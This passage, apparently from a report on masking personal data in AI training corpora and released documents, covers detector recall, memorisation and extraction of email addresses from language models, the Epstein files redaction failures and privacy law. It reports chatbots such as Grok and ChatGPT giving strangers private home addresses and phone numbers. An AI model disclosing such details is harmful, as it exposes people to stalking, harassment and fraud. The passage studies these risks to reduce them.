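| StarCoder 2: scientific papers | emails |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-2 | emails, public IP addresses |
| Moltbook Files | emails, phone numbers, payment cards, bank accounts (IBANs), two US tax and social security numbers, cryptocurrency addresses, some keys and passwords |

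BigCode built the detector StarPII because neither pattern matching nor commercial tools detected PII in code well enough. On BigCode's labelled code, StarPII had an F1 above 90% for names, emails and IP addresses, but only 73% for passwords, according to *StarCoder*. The developers replaced each detected IP address with one of five made-up private addresses, which can't belong to a computer on the public internet.

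As the table shows, StarCoder 2's developers used the full set of labels only on code and discussions about code. They kept the names in scientific papers, which makes sense because authors want credit for their work. Their treatment of usernames in discussion threads is harder to defend. They replaced each participant's username with a numbered one, such as username_1, and removed other mentions of it. But *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that this step left in the usernames of people who were mentioned in a thread but hadn't posted in it. Unless StarPII caught those usernames, these people got less protection than the participants.

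FineWeb is far larger, with 15 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb's developers masked only email addresses and public IP addresses for the public release. If a web page read "Maria Riemann, 212-555-0123, maria@example.com", FineWeb's patterns would remove the email address but leave her name and phone number. *EngGPT2* warns that names and phone numbers may still be present in FineWeb-2 too.

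Maria Riemann's phone number would not be a miss in the usual sense, because the patterns worked as their developers intended, but it is as readable as if a masker had missed it. Developers have reasons to keep the policy this narrow. A masker that removed every name from the web would remove scientists, politicians and novelists along with private people, and a model trained on the result would know little about any of them. A model learns much less from phone numbers, but patterns for detecting them produce many false alarms, as the tutoring transcripts showed.

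*The Moltbook Files* (2026) presents a newer corpus, made up of posts and comments from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The corpus developers used Presidio to detect seven types of PII and wrote three patterns of their own. One finds API keys that start with "sk-", so it misses keys with any other prefix. Another finds whatever follows the word "password" or an abbreviation of it, so it would miss the password in "log in with hunter2". The third finds cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases by looking for at least 12 consecutive words from a standard list. The seven Presidio types did not include names or street addresses.

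The masking changed 12,435 of about 2.66 million text fields, or 0.5%. This figure doesn't measure how well the masking worked, because it includes false detections and omits missed identifiers. Presidio labeled 541 strings as US Social Security numbers but only two as payment cards. Some of the 541 are probably other nine-digit numbers, because Social Security numbers, unlike card numbers, have no checksum that could rule out false matches.

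### Personal data in RVL-CDIP

Some corpora contain PII because nobody masked them. RVL-CDIP is a public set of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers have used since 2015 to test document classifiers. The pages come from a collection of about seven million documents that became public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026), an audit of the set, reports that 15,956 of the pages, or 4.0%, contain sensitive personal data.

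| Type | Number found |
|---|---|
| Date of birth | 12,800 |
| Place of birth | 6,125 |
| Marital or parental status | 4,228 |
| Home address | 3,908 |
| Citizenship or nationality | 2,647 |
| US Social Security number | 2,342 |
| Home telephone number | 1,801 |
| Sex or gender | 602 |
| Age | 219 |
| Health status | 60 |
| Religious affiliation | 43 |

Much of this data is on résumés. In an earlier sample of the test set's résumé category, Larson and Leach's team found a date of birth on 43.6% of pages and a Social Security number on 7.7%. Employers at the time routinely used Social Security numbers to identify staff, and some kept scans of driving licences and Social Security cards. A page with someone's name, birth date, birthplace, home address and Social Security number contains most of what an identity thief needs.

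Larson and Leach would have preferred to find the data automatically, so they tested four detectors against their own annotations: Presidio, Google DLP, Amazon Comprehend and Microsoft's Azure language service. They judged all four unsuitable, mainly because of the detectors' label sets. Only two of the 11 types, Social Security numbers and ages, have a label in all four detectors, and seven types have no label in any of them. Some detectors find addresses and phone numbers, but they can't tell a home address from an employer's. Masking every address would have blanked out the letterhead of nearly every business letter in the set.

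The detectors' recall for Social Security numbers also varied. On a sample of 1,773 annotated documents, it was 0.97 for Presidio, 0.93 for Google, 0.77 for Amazon and 0.70 for Azure. Recall was measured by document, so it reflects how often a detector noticed that a document contained a number, not whether it could have covered the number on the page. If the same rates applied to all 2,342 numbers, Presidio would miss about 70 and Azure about 700. Presidio's lead is unusual given its poor results in other tests, but its patterns suit numbers with a fixed format.

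Nine people annotated the pages of RVL-CDIP by hand for an earlier study. Two people checked about half of the dataset and one expert checked the rest alone, so the published counts probably leave out some identifiers. The team rejected crowdsourcing partly because it would have shown the data to many more strangers. They also didn't record names, which appear on most letters and are usually harmless there. Larson and Leach then replaced the other details with surrogates and released the result as a new version. A résumé in that version has a false birth date and Social Security number but keeps the person's real name and career.

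Larson and Leach found Social Security numbers in all four of the other datasets they checked from the same tobacco collection as RVL-CDIP. Of 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP, 22 describe models pre-trained on the tobacco collection or a corpus derived from it. Many of these models only sort pages into categories such as "invoice" or "letter", so they can't output a Social Security number. The more direct exposure comes from the original images, which anyone who has downloaded them since 2015 can still read.

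### How a model memorises an identifier

Memorisation means that a model has stored training text closely enough to reproduce it. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in the training text. This mostly teaches the model general patterns, such as that a phone number often follows "call me at", but from some passages the model also learns to favour one particular number. The weights contain no searchable list of these numbers, so nobody can look one up and delete it. To find them, researchers usually have to prompt the model many times and check what it writes.

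*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) calls an email address extractable if it is in the training data and some prompt leads the model to write it, and discoverable if the model writes it when prompted with the exact words that preceded it in the training text. Discoverability is easier to test, but the test requires the training text, which an outsider usually doesn't have. A test for extraction can only give a minimum number of extractable addresses, since there is always another prompt to try.

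Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, according to earlier research that Borkar and colleagues cite. A phone number that a masker missed is therefore at less risk if it appears on one obscure page than if it appears on a page that hundreds of sites have copied.

Early evidence on PII extraction was mixed. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues used simple techniques on BERT models trained on clinical notes and mostly failed to extract sensitive data. That may be partly because BERT is built to fill gaps in text, not to continue it. In 2023, Lukas and colleagues formally defined PII extraction, proposed several attacks, and tested them against existing defences, including scrubbing (masking PII in the training text) and differentially private training, such as the DP-SGD that Amin and colleagues used.

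### Removing some addresses can expose others

Borkar and colleagues studied how one person's PII affects the risk to someone else's. For their main experiments, they took GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles with email addresses inserted. The addresses came from the public emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and each appeared only once. The researchers then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses. They had first checked that the original model didn't produce any of them from the same prompts.

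The researchers saved a copy of the model after each tenth of the training and tested every copy. The model reproduced some addresses as soon as it had trained on them (immediate memorisation), but later stopped reproducing some of these. It reproduced others only after it had gone on to train on different text, which the researchers call assisted memorisation. Late in training, assisted memorisation was about three times as common as immediate memorisation.

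The later text mattered because it resembled the address. The researchers found 177 cases of assisted memorisation, removed the training passages that overlapped with those addresses, such as passages containing the same names, and repeated that part of the training. The model then produced only ten of the 177 addresses. In a smaller test, they replaced the later text with other text chosen at random from the same dataset, and the model produced the addresses in about 36% of trials.

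This is relevant to corpora like FineWeb, whose developers mask email addresses but not names. If the masking pattern misses an address containing the name McCarthy, other occurrences of that name in the corpus might help a model memorise the address. That is a guess based on Borkar and colleagues' results, since they didn't test a corpus masked this way.

Some of the addresses could also be lucky guesses. A model trained on many addresses made of a first name, a dot and a surname can generate a new one that happens to exist. Holding back half of the addresses, as Amin and colleagues did with their records, would show how often this happens. Whether an address was guessed makes little difference to its owner, but it matters for masking, because removing an address from the training data won't stop a model from guessing it.

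Two further experiments resemble masking more closely. In the first, the researchers trained ten models, starting with 10% of the addresses and adding another 10% for each new model. With top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the 40 most likely, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283, almost five times as many, from the model trained on all of them. Adding more addresses also made those in the first 10% easier to extract, by a factor of more than seven in the largest case.

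In the second experiment, the researchers simulated requests to remove personal data. They extracted as many addresses as they could with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. They then deleted those addresses from the training data, trained a new model from the same starting point and repeated the 25,000 prompts. The new model didn't produce the deleted addresses, but it produced others that hadn't come out before. It took four rounds of deleting and retraining before the prompts extracted no more addresses, and different prompts might still have extracted some.

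The same thing happened when they deleted a random tenth of the addresses. Training is partly random, so they also trained five models on the full data for comparison. The models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than those five did, which suggests that the deletions themselves had an effect.

The first model was probably already close to producing the newly exposed addresses. It assigned them a higher probability, as measured by perplexity, than addresses that no model ever produced. Borkar and colleagues compare the effect to peeling an onion, because removing one layer of memorised addresses exposes the next.

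The first experiment suggests that a masker with imperfect recall can still greatly reduce extraction, since halving the number of addresses cut the number extracted by 80%. It also suggests that masking other people's addresses usually lowers the risk to those that remain. But the second experiment found that masking can raise the risk for particular people. If a masker removes Ana's address and misses Ben's, the retrained model may reveal Ben's even though the original never did. A developer who masks the addresses a model reveals therefore needs to test the retrained model too, because it may reveal others.

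It is uncertain how far this applies to current models. The researchers also saw assisted memorisation in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, but these too are small by today's standards. They studied only email addresses and deleted them outright, whereas a masker usually leaves a placeholder. A masker's misses include many of the odd spellings and rare names described earlier, so they aren't a random selection, and a model may memorise them more or less easily than ordinary addresses.

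### Chatbots that give out phone numbers and home addresses

Reports of chatbots giving people's contact details to strangers have become common since late 2025. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested Grok, xAI's chatbot. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré describes entering the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, often with just the word "address". For ten of them, Grok immediately gave the correct current home address. It gave a former address for seven and a correct work address for four. It often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives without being asked. In about a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names, and it flatly refused only once.

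Ten out of 33 is about 30%, but the test was small, and the journalists who ran it don't explain how they chose the names. It shows that Grok would do this readily, but we can't use it to estimate how many Americans Grok could locate.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused comparable requests in the same test. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) got similar refusals from those three and from Meta AI, but his question was easy to refuse because he asked for "someone's home address" without giving a name. When he asked where else he could look, Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT at first described such services only in general terms, but named ten when he asked for names.

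Refusals also vary from one request to the next. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. This time Grok refused, even when he said it was a matter of life and death. Claude, Gemini and Perplexity also refused. ChatGPT gave him a former address and a number he had used for many years. Both were in a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

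Other people found out because strangers started calling them. *AI gave me your number* (Cuthbertson, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who had more than a month of calls from people looking for a lawyer, a locksmith or a product designer. The callers all said that Google's AI had given them the number. Novak mentions a software developer in Israel who received customer-service calls for the same reason.

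*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes the most detailed case, that of a Spanish engineer identified only as Fernando. Between August and October 2026, he received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses, including an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a mango seller. A pharmacy customer sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. Gemini Flash was the source in every case he could trace except one, in which a Russian cook looking for work had got the number from ChatGPT.

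### Memorised, retrieved or invented

A chatbot can produce a real phone number in three ways. It may have memorised the number in training. It may have found the number on the web while answering, which is called retrieval. Or it may have invented a plausible number that happens to belong to someone. The answer can look the same in all three cases, but there are ways to tell them apart:

| Source | What would support it |
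|---|---|
| Memorised | the number is in the training data with the same person or business, and still comes out with web search switched off |
| Retrieved | the answer cites a page containing the number, and the number no longer comes out with web search switched off |
| Invented | neither the training data nor the web connects the number with that person or business |

Only the developers can search the training data of models like Gemini and ChatGPT, so outsiders can rarely prove that a model memorised or invented a number. It is easier to show that a model retrieved one. Sherman notes that Grok's answers, in Futurism's screenshots, cited a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, as the source of at least some of the home addresses. Grok had probably looked them up. ChatGPT probably retrieved Novak's details too, since they match a particular document and he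 says the chatbot did a search.

Fernando's case is harder to explain. He has had his number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) summarises two explanations that experts gave the newspaper El País. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have appeared on business pages that ended up in the training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, suggests the models may have invented it, because language models don't choose digits evenly and can produce some combinations repeatedly. Google also called the number a possible hallucination.

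Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, which leaves more than 100 million possibilities. If a model chose among them evenly, two customers would almost never get the same number. So either the number was in the data or the model strongly favors certain digits, as the machine-written numbers that Brynjólfsson and colleagues describe suggest. A Google search for the number found nothing, which makes a current web page less likely as the source but doesn't exclude one that has since disappeared. ChatGPT gave the same number, which suggests a shared source, though two models trained on similar text could also favor the same digits. This evidence doesn't clearly support one explanation over the other.

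None of these cases proves that a masking system failed. Proof would require evidence that the number was in a masked text, that the masker was supposed to remove phone numbers, and that the chatbot got the number from that text. Data brokers publish home addresses on purpose. The PDF with Novak's details comes closest, because one might expect a government agency to black out a private address before releasing a document, but Novak doesn't report whether anyone tried.

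Better masking of training data would therefore have prevented few of these disclosures, and perhaps none. It can't affect what a chatbot retrieves from a live page or stop a model from inventing a number. Some forms of masking could add real numbers to a corpus. Larson and Leach replaced home phone numbers in RVL-CDIP with random ones that follow the North American numbering rules, and some of those may well belong to somebody. BigCode's private IP addresses avoid this problem, as would the US phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199, which are reserved for fiction.

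A filter on the chatbot's output could catch a number from any of the three sources, but it would have the same problem that Larson and Leach found in the four detectors. Customers needed the pharmacy's real phone number, and a filter that removed every phone number would have hidden it along with Fernando's. To remove only Fernando's, the filter would have had to distinguish it from the pharmacy's, and neither the digits nor the surrounding sentence would have shown that it wasn't the pharmacy's.

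## Harm to the people exposed and liability for the exposure

Fernando, the engineer who kept getting calls meant for businesses, could have stopped them by changing his phone number. Other identifiers are harder to change, and some can't be changed at all.

### How exposure leads to harm

Fraud usually starts with account or identity numbers. A thief who has a card number, its expiry date and its security code can shop online until the owner cancels the card. A US Social Security number is more dangerous because, with the owner's name and birth date, it can be enough to apply for credit as the owner. The government rarely issues a new number, and a birth date never changes. The old résumés in RVL-CDIP therefore still put any applicants who are alive at risk.

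A stalker or someone with a grudge can use a person's home address, phone number or workplace to reach them. Moving house makes the old address useless, but it is expensive and protects the person only until the new address gets out.

Medical records and accounts of sexual abuse harm the people they describe as soon as the wrong person reads them, and an employer or neighbour who has read them can't be made to forget what they say.

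### Why the same miss can be trivial or severe

The harm of exposure comes from the combination of the identifier and the content, which recall does not measure. A name on an invoice shows that someone bought printer paper, but the same name on a list of sexual-abuse victims can change how everyone that person knows treats them.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 names, 990 on business letters and ten on statements by abuse victims. Masker A misses 50 names, all on letters, so its recall is 0.95. Masker B misses ten names on letters and five on statements, so its recall is 0.985. B has the higher recall, but it exposes half of the victims and A exposes none. If exposing one victim does as much harm as exposing w names on letters, the total harm is 50 for A and 10 + 5w for B. A is therefore better whenever w is above 8, and most people would probably set w far higher.

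Weighting misses by type of identifier doesn't account for how the harm varies with the document. REDACT, for example, puts a name in the medium sensitivity tier whether it appears on an invoice or in a police statement.

### The Epstein files

In November 2025 the US Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which ordered the Department of Justice to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in custody in 2019. The act let the department withhold details that identify victims, and the department told its reviewers to black out those details. The largest release, on 30 January 2026, contained more than three million pages, 180,000 images and 2,000 videos.

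Two days later, lawyers for the victims asked a court to intervene. They said thousands of missed redactions had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down", according to *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026). The exposed material included names, email addresses and nude photographs that showed faces. One woman said she had received death threats after 51 entries included her private banking information, and she had to try to shut down her cards and accounts. The department withdrew several thousand documents and blamed "technical or human error".

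Survivors have since described other kinds of harm. *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026), which the law firm Erickson Kramer Osborne filed for a survivor, alleges that strangers phone, email and threaten the women and accuse them of conspiring with Epstein. A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima helps explain the accusation. Some victims had worked as Epstein's assistants, and people who didn't know they were victims were sharing affectionate emails that the women say he demanded from them. These reports come from survivors and their lawyers, so they show what kinds of harm occurred but not how common each one was.

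Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the errors affected ".001 percent of all the materials", which, taken literally, is 30 of the three million pages. But the department had retracted at least 9,500 documents by 5 February, according to the complaint. Even at one page each, these would be about 0.3% of the release, some 300 times Blanche's figure. Some of the retracted documents may have exposed no identifiers, but it is unlikely that this was true of nearly all of them.

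Both percentages make the release look safe, but the number of people exposed does not. The *Journal* searched for the full names of 47 victims and found 43 of them readable, or 91%. Several names appeared more than 100 times. The *Journal* doesn't explain how it chose the 47, and the true share was probably lower. The victims' lawyers had given the department a list of 350 names in December, and nearly 100 people would be about 28% of that list. Even 28% is a very poor result for a process meant to protect everyone on the list.

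### What the reviewers missed

Many of the misses were names that reviewers had masked elsewhere, sometimes in the same document. In a 2008 email about which victims to contact, they blacked out ten names and left one readable in the middle of the list. DW's *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster, describes a transcript in which a survivor's name is masked until the last page, where a lawyer thanks her by name. House Oversight Democrats (2026) described a document that named a victim 20 times. After she reported it, the department masked three mentions and left 17. Associated Press reporters also found names masked in one copy of a file and readable in another.

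Other misses happened because the department searched for listed names, and its list didn't include every form of a victim's name. Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) quotes a letter of 5 February in which the department told judges that victims and their lawyers had identified "new identifiers (such as nicknames, email addresses, and family names)". It was now searching for these too. The department already knew that relatives' names could identify a victim, because it had put some of them on its list and told reviewers to mask any others.

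In several cases, one document revealed a victim's first name and another revealed her surname, so a reader could put them together. A reviewer who checks each document separately could easily consider both harmless. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Letter on Maxwell and Epstein file redactions* (2025) had warned judges about this risk six weeks before the January release.

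In other files, the reviewers found the identifier but failed to hide it. Some names and email addresses had only a thin line through them, and double-clicking some other redactions revealed the text underneath. The complaint also alleges that readers could copy the hidden text out of some PDFs. A tester who planted a seed sample in such a file and looked only at the page would see a black box and count the seed as masked. To find this kind of leak, the tester would have to search the text stored in the file.

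The failures also affected people other than the victims. One transcript showed a jail worker's Social Security number and birth date. The FBI discovered that the release also named members of the division that had helped process the files. Raw Story's *FBI security scare as it reveals own staff 'inadvertently' named* (2026) describes internal emails in which an official identified 75 documents to take down and reported that a bot was searching the department's website for staff names to redact.

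Reviewers also masked text they should have left readable. The department told them to leave Epstein's own email addresses in, but they blacked out at least one. Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that the Republican-led committee faulted the administration both for exposing victims and for concealing the names of Epstein's alleged co-conspirators.

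### What people did and what software did

The available evidence points to a mostly manual redaction process. The Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026) told reviewers to read each document and mark the redactions themselves. The review software highlighted names from a confidential list of victims, but the department warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and didn't work on spreadsheets and image files. A few witnesses had testified under first-name pseudonyms such as "Matt", which the department left off the list because they were too common, so reviewers had to judge those names from context.

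The Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress on the day of the release, describes more than 500 reviewers, followed by 40 specialised attorneys who checked a sample of their work. Sampling is a good way to find common mistakes, but it can't correct mistakes in documents outside the sample. If the attorneys had checked a random 5% of the documents (an invented figure), about 95% of the documents with a missed name would have been released unchanged, unless errors in the sample led someone to check the rest.

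The reviewers also had little time. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026) reports that one division required each reviewer to cover 1,000 pages a day, and that more than two-thirds of its 232 reviewers fell short. In an eight-hour day, that target allows about 29 seconds per page. The House committee presumes in its report that speed caused the failures, which is plausible, but speed doesn't explain why a reader could remove some redactions with a double click.

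The victims' lawyers say the department failed to run a basic keyword search for the victims' names before publishing. In its letter, the department describes such searches, but only for some of the material, including files covered by a New York court order. Both accounts could be true if nobody searched the whole release. A complete search would probably have caught many of the full names the *Journal* found, since the *Journal* found them through the department's public search page. It wouldn't have caught nicknames, misspellings or names in photographs.

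It is also unclear whether AI was involved. In a sworn declaration in November 2026, the department identified its review software as Everlaw. Phang (2026), a legal commentator who is suing the department over withheld records, described this as an admission that it had used "AI software". But according to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026), Everlaw offers generative AI tools and it was unclear whether reviewers had used them. Highlighting that can miss a misspelled name sounds like ordinary text matching. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens when a masking process fails, but not of the error rates of Presidio, Privacy Filter or any other automatic detector.

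### Why withdrawing the files didn't undo the exposure

After the release, the department promised to take down any file that a victim reported and to repost a corrected version, ideally within 24 to 36 hours. Victims had to find the files themselves, which meant rereading accounts of their own abuse while other people were already copying the files. The lawyers said that some victims had submitted more than 100 links.

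DW's investigation shows how quickly the copies spread. By mid-February its journalists had downloaded more than 800,000 files from the department's website. They obtained an earlier set from a public archive and compared the two using hashes, digital fingerprints that change if a file does. They found that the department had removed more than 500,000 files between the first days of the release and DW's download. DW doesn't say how many of these identified a victim, and some may have been duplicates. But they were still in the archive, where the department couldn't correct them.

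Corrections can even draw attention to what they hide. DW's journalists compared files that had the same name but different hashes and found versions with new redactions. Anyone who has both versions can see which words the department later hid. Redacting a name after publication still helps, since most readers will only see the current version, but it protects people much less than redacting it beforehand.

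Six months after the release, DW still found dozens of files on the department's website with names, faces or email addresses that could identify survivors, witnesses or informants. These included the transcript with the name on its last page.

### Who is answerable

The organisation that releases a text is usually the first to be held responsible for what it contains. In the US, the Privacy Act of 1974 forbids government agencies to disclose certain records about a person without that person's consent, with some exceptions. To win damages, the person must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, so an honest mistake isn't enough.

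The survivors' lawyers argue that the department chose speed over privacy even though it knew the limits of its software. The warning in the December letter supports their argument because it shows that officials expected some errors. But the department could also cite that warning, along with its layers of review, as evidence that it took the risk seriously. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports that the department asked the court to dismiss the claims because the disclosure wasn't wilful. In November 2026 a judge let five survivors' claim against the department go ahead, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026). A ruling at this stage doesn't decide whether the department broke the law.

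Some of the lawyers' allegations may not hold up. The lawyers allege that nobody checked foreign-language documents, or files that the software couldn't open, for victims' details. The department told Congress that it hadn't released those documents, and if that is true, they can't have exposed anyone.

Even if the survivors win, the Privacy Act may not compensate them for the worst of the harm. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled that "actual damages" under the Act do not include mental or emotional distress. A woman could claim the cost of moving house but might get nothing for living in fear.

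People whose data is exposed can also sue sites that host or republish the text. The survivors are suing Google, and Elon Musk's company xAI is also a defendant. Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* quotes the allegation that Google still shows victims' details "in search results, cached pages, and archived materials" after a request to remove them. The complaint also covers text written by Google's AI search tool. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content that others provide, but whether it protects a summary written by the company's own model is less clear.

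Like a search engine, the host of a public dataset keeps text available that it didn't write. In the EU, people can often require whoever controls a dataset to erase their details. The controller must then inform everyone who received those details from it of the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Informing everyone is usually impossible when thousands of strangers have downloaded the corpus.

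The supplier of the masking software is the hardest of the three to hold responsible. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. A hosted masking service is normally a processor, with its own duties to keep the data secure and follow the controller's instructions. A developer who only publishes a model for others to run never receives the text, so it is normally neither a controller nor a processor. If a hospital runs Presidio on its own computers and publishes a letter with a missed name, the hospital, not Presidio's developer Microsoft, is responsible for the exposure.

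### Breach notification and penalties

A name that masking missed in a published text can count as a personal data breach under the GDPR, which covers accidental or deliberate unauthorised disclosure. The controller must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay.

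Masking failures are hard to report within this timetable because a miss produces no error message. An organisation that never checks its output may not learn of a leak until a stranger phones one of its patients. Not checking isn't a safe way to avoid the duty to report, because the GDPR also requires controllers to test their security measures regularly where the risk calls for it. Fines for poor security or late notification can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For violations of the GDPR's basic principles, the limits are €20 million and 4%. People can also claim compensation, including for distress.

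HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, and companies that handle patient data for them. One way to de-identify a record under HIPAA is to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates. If a masker misses a name, the record doesn't meet that standard and HIPAA still protects it. The organisation must then treat an unauthorised disclosure as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The assessment must consider which identifiers and medical details were involved, who received them, whether anyone viewed them, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. This assessment comes closer than recall does to measuring severity, because it considers the identifiers and the medical details together.

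Under HIPAA, the organisation has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the patients. A breach counts as discovered once reasonable diligence would have revealed it. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the organisation must also notify the federal government within the same period. Civil penalties depend on how culpable the organisation was and can reach about $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same rule. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, but some state laws let them bring similar claims.

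Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, decided a case in 2024 that shows how little information it takes to cause serious harm. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet. Staff had overlooked a hidden worksheet that listed the surname, initials, rank and role of all 9,483 officers and employees. The file was online for less than three hours, but the chief constable said within a week that dissident republicans, who have attacked police officers, had the list. A surname with initials would be a minor miss in most datasets, but here it identified people as potential targets, and some of them moved house.

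The ICO fined the police £750,000 under the UK's version of the GDPR. It said the fine would have been £5.6 million without its policy of reducing penalties for public bodies. The failure was a human error, as most of the failures in the Epstein files seem to have been, and a simple check for hidden worksheets would have prevented it.

### What a supplier's disclaimer changes

Suppliers of masking tools usually warn that their tools miss some identifiers. OpenAI, for example, describes Privacy Filter as an "aid". Microsoft publishes Presidio under the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is" and excludes the developer's liability for damages.

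Such terms mainly affect the relationship between the supplier and the user. A company that publishes a customer's phone number because Presidio missed it will find it hard to recover its losses from Microsoft. A paid service may offer better terms, such as a promise to cover some losses, but only if the company negotiates them.

The disclaimer doesn't bind the person whose number was exposed, because that person never agreed to it. It also doesn't reduce the company's duties to regulators. It can even make the company's position worse, since a company that ignored a clear warning can hardly argue that it expected the tool to find everything. But the disclaimer doesn't excuse a hosted service that fails in its own duties as a processor, for example by keeping unmasked text in an insecure log.

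The organisation that uses a masking model has the most responsibility to the people the model exposes, but it may know only the F1 score in the model card. The developer knows most about which identifiers the model misses, yet usually has the least responsibility to those people.

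## What reduces missed identifiers, and by how much

An organisation that uses a masker can add a second detector, adjust the first one to mask more, retrain it, replace placeholders with surrogates or have people check the output. Each measure has a drawback and leaves some identifiers readable.

### Combining detectors

In November 2026, Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on their 100 synthetic résumés. The first uses only patterns. The second is Presidio, with extra patterns for street addresses, ZIP codes and birth dates. The third, a hybrid, detects people's names with Presidio and everything else with patterns. The fourth, a "fast hybrid", drops Presidio and detects names directly with spaCy, the NER tool that Presidio runs on. All four also remove the applicant's own name, which the system has on file.

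The researchers counted a value as leaked if it still appeared in the output as a whole word. Their measure of protection is

PII caught = 1 − leaked values / all values

The patterns missed 100 of the 900 values, so they caught 88.9%. To measure over-redaction, the researchers also checked whether 600 business terms, such as employers and skills, were still in the text after masking.

| Design | PII caught | Business terms kept | Median time per résumé |
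|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

Adding a name detector eliminated every miss and increased processing time by as little as 13 milliseconds, while a typical call to the language model took nine seconds. The hybrids caught no more than Presidio did, so their only advantage over it was speed.

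The 100% result is weak evidence about real text. The patterns had let through only the referees' names, which came from a list of five, so the name detector had to recognise just five names in one kind of line. Yashwant and colleagues expect all four designs to miss some PII in messy real text.

Patterns and name detectors work well together because they miss different things. Suppose a text contains 1,000 identifiers, each of two detectors misses 100 of them, and the system masks whatever either one marks. The result depends entirely on how many misses the two have in common:

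| Misses in common | Identifiers left readable | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.95 |
| 10 (expected if misses are independent) | 10 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Two NER models trained on similar text will probably miss many of the same unusual names, so a second one may add little recall while still adding false alarms. An operator choosing a second detector should therefore check how many of the first one's misses it catches. If the first detector misses 100 identifiers, a second with a recall of 0.60 that catches 80 of them is more useful than one with a recall of 0.90 that catches ten.

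### Making a detector mask more

Most detectors have a threshold that an operator can lower to mask more text. Privacy Filter chooses a whole sequence of tags at once, so it has six adjustable numbers instead. According to OpenAI, these raise or lower the scores for staying outside a span, starting one, continuing it, ending it, and moving directly from one span to the next.

Suppose the model gives a lone surname a probability of 0.30 of being a name and 0.70 of being ordinary text. By default, it leaves the surname readable. If the operator raises the score for starting a span enough to triple its weight, the model masks the surname because 0.90 exceeds 0.70. For single words, this works like lowering the masking threshold from 0.50 to 0.25, since 3 × 0.25 equals the remaining 0.75, so the model will also mask any other word whose probability of being a name is above 0.25. OpenAI doesn't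 publish recall or precision for different settings, so operators have to measure the effect on their own text.

A test on student essays shows how much over-redaction each avoided miss can cost. Ji, Shen and colleagues, in *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, trained GPT-4o-mini to find students' names, email addresses, phone numbers and personal web addresses. They then trained a "verifier" to check each detection and discard those it classed as harmless. One version of the verifier answers only true or false, and the other writes out its reasoning first. A verifier can't find anything new, so adding one has much the same effect as raising a threshold. These are the results on 13,613 essays:

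| System | Identifiers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, true or false only | 572 | 289 |
| Verifier with reasoning | 391 | 790 |
| No verifier | 119 | 1,817 |

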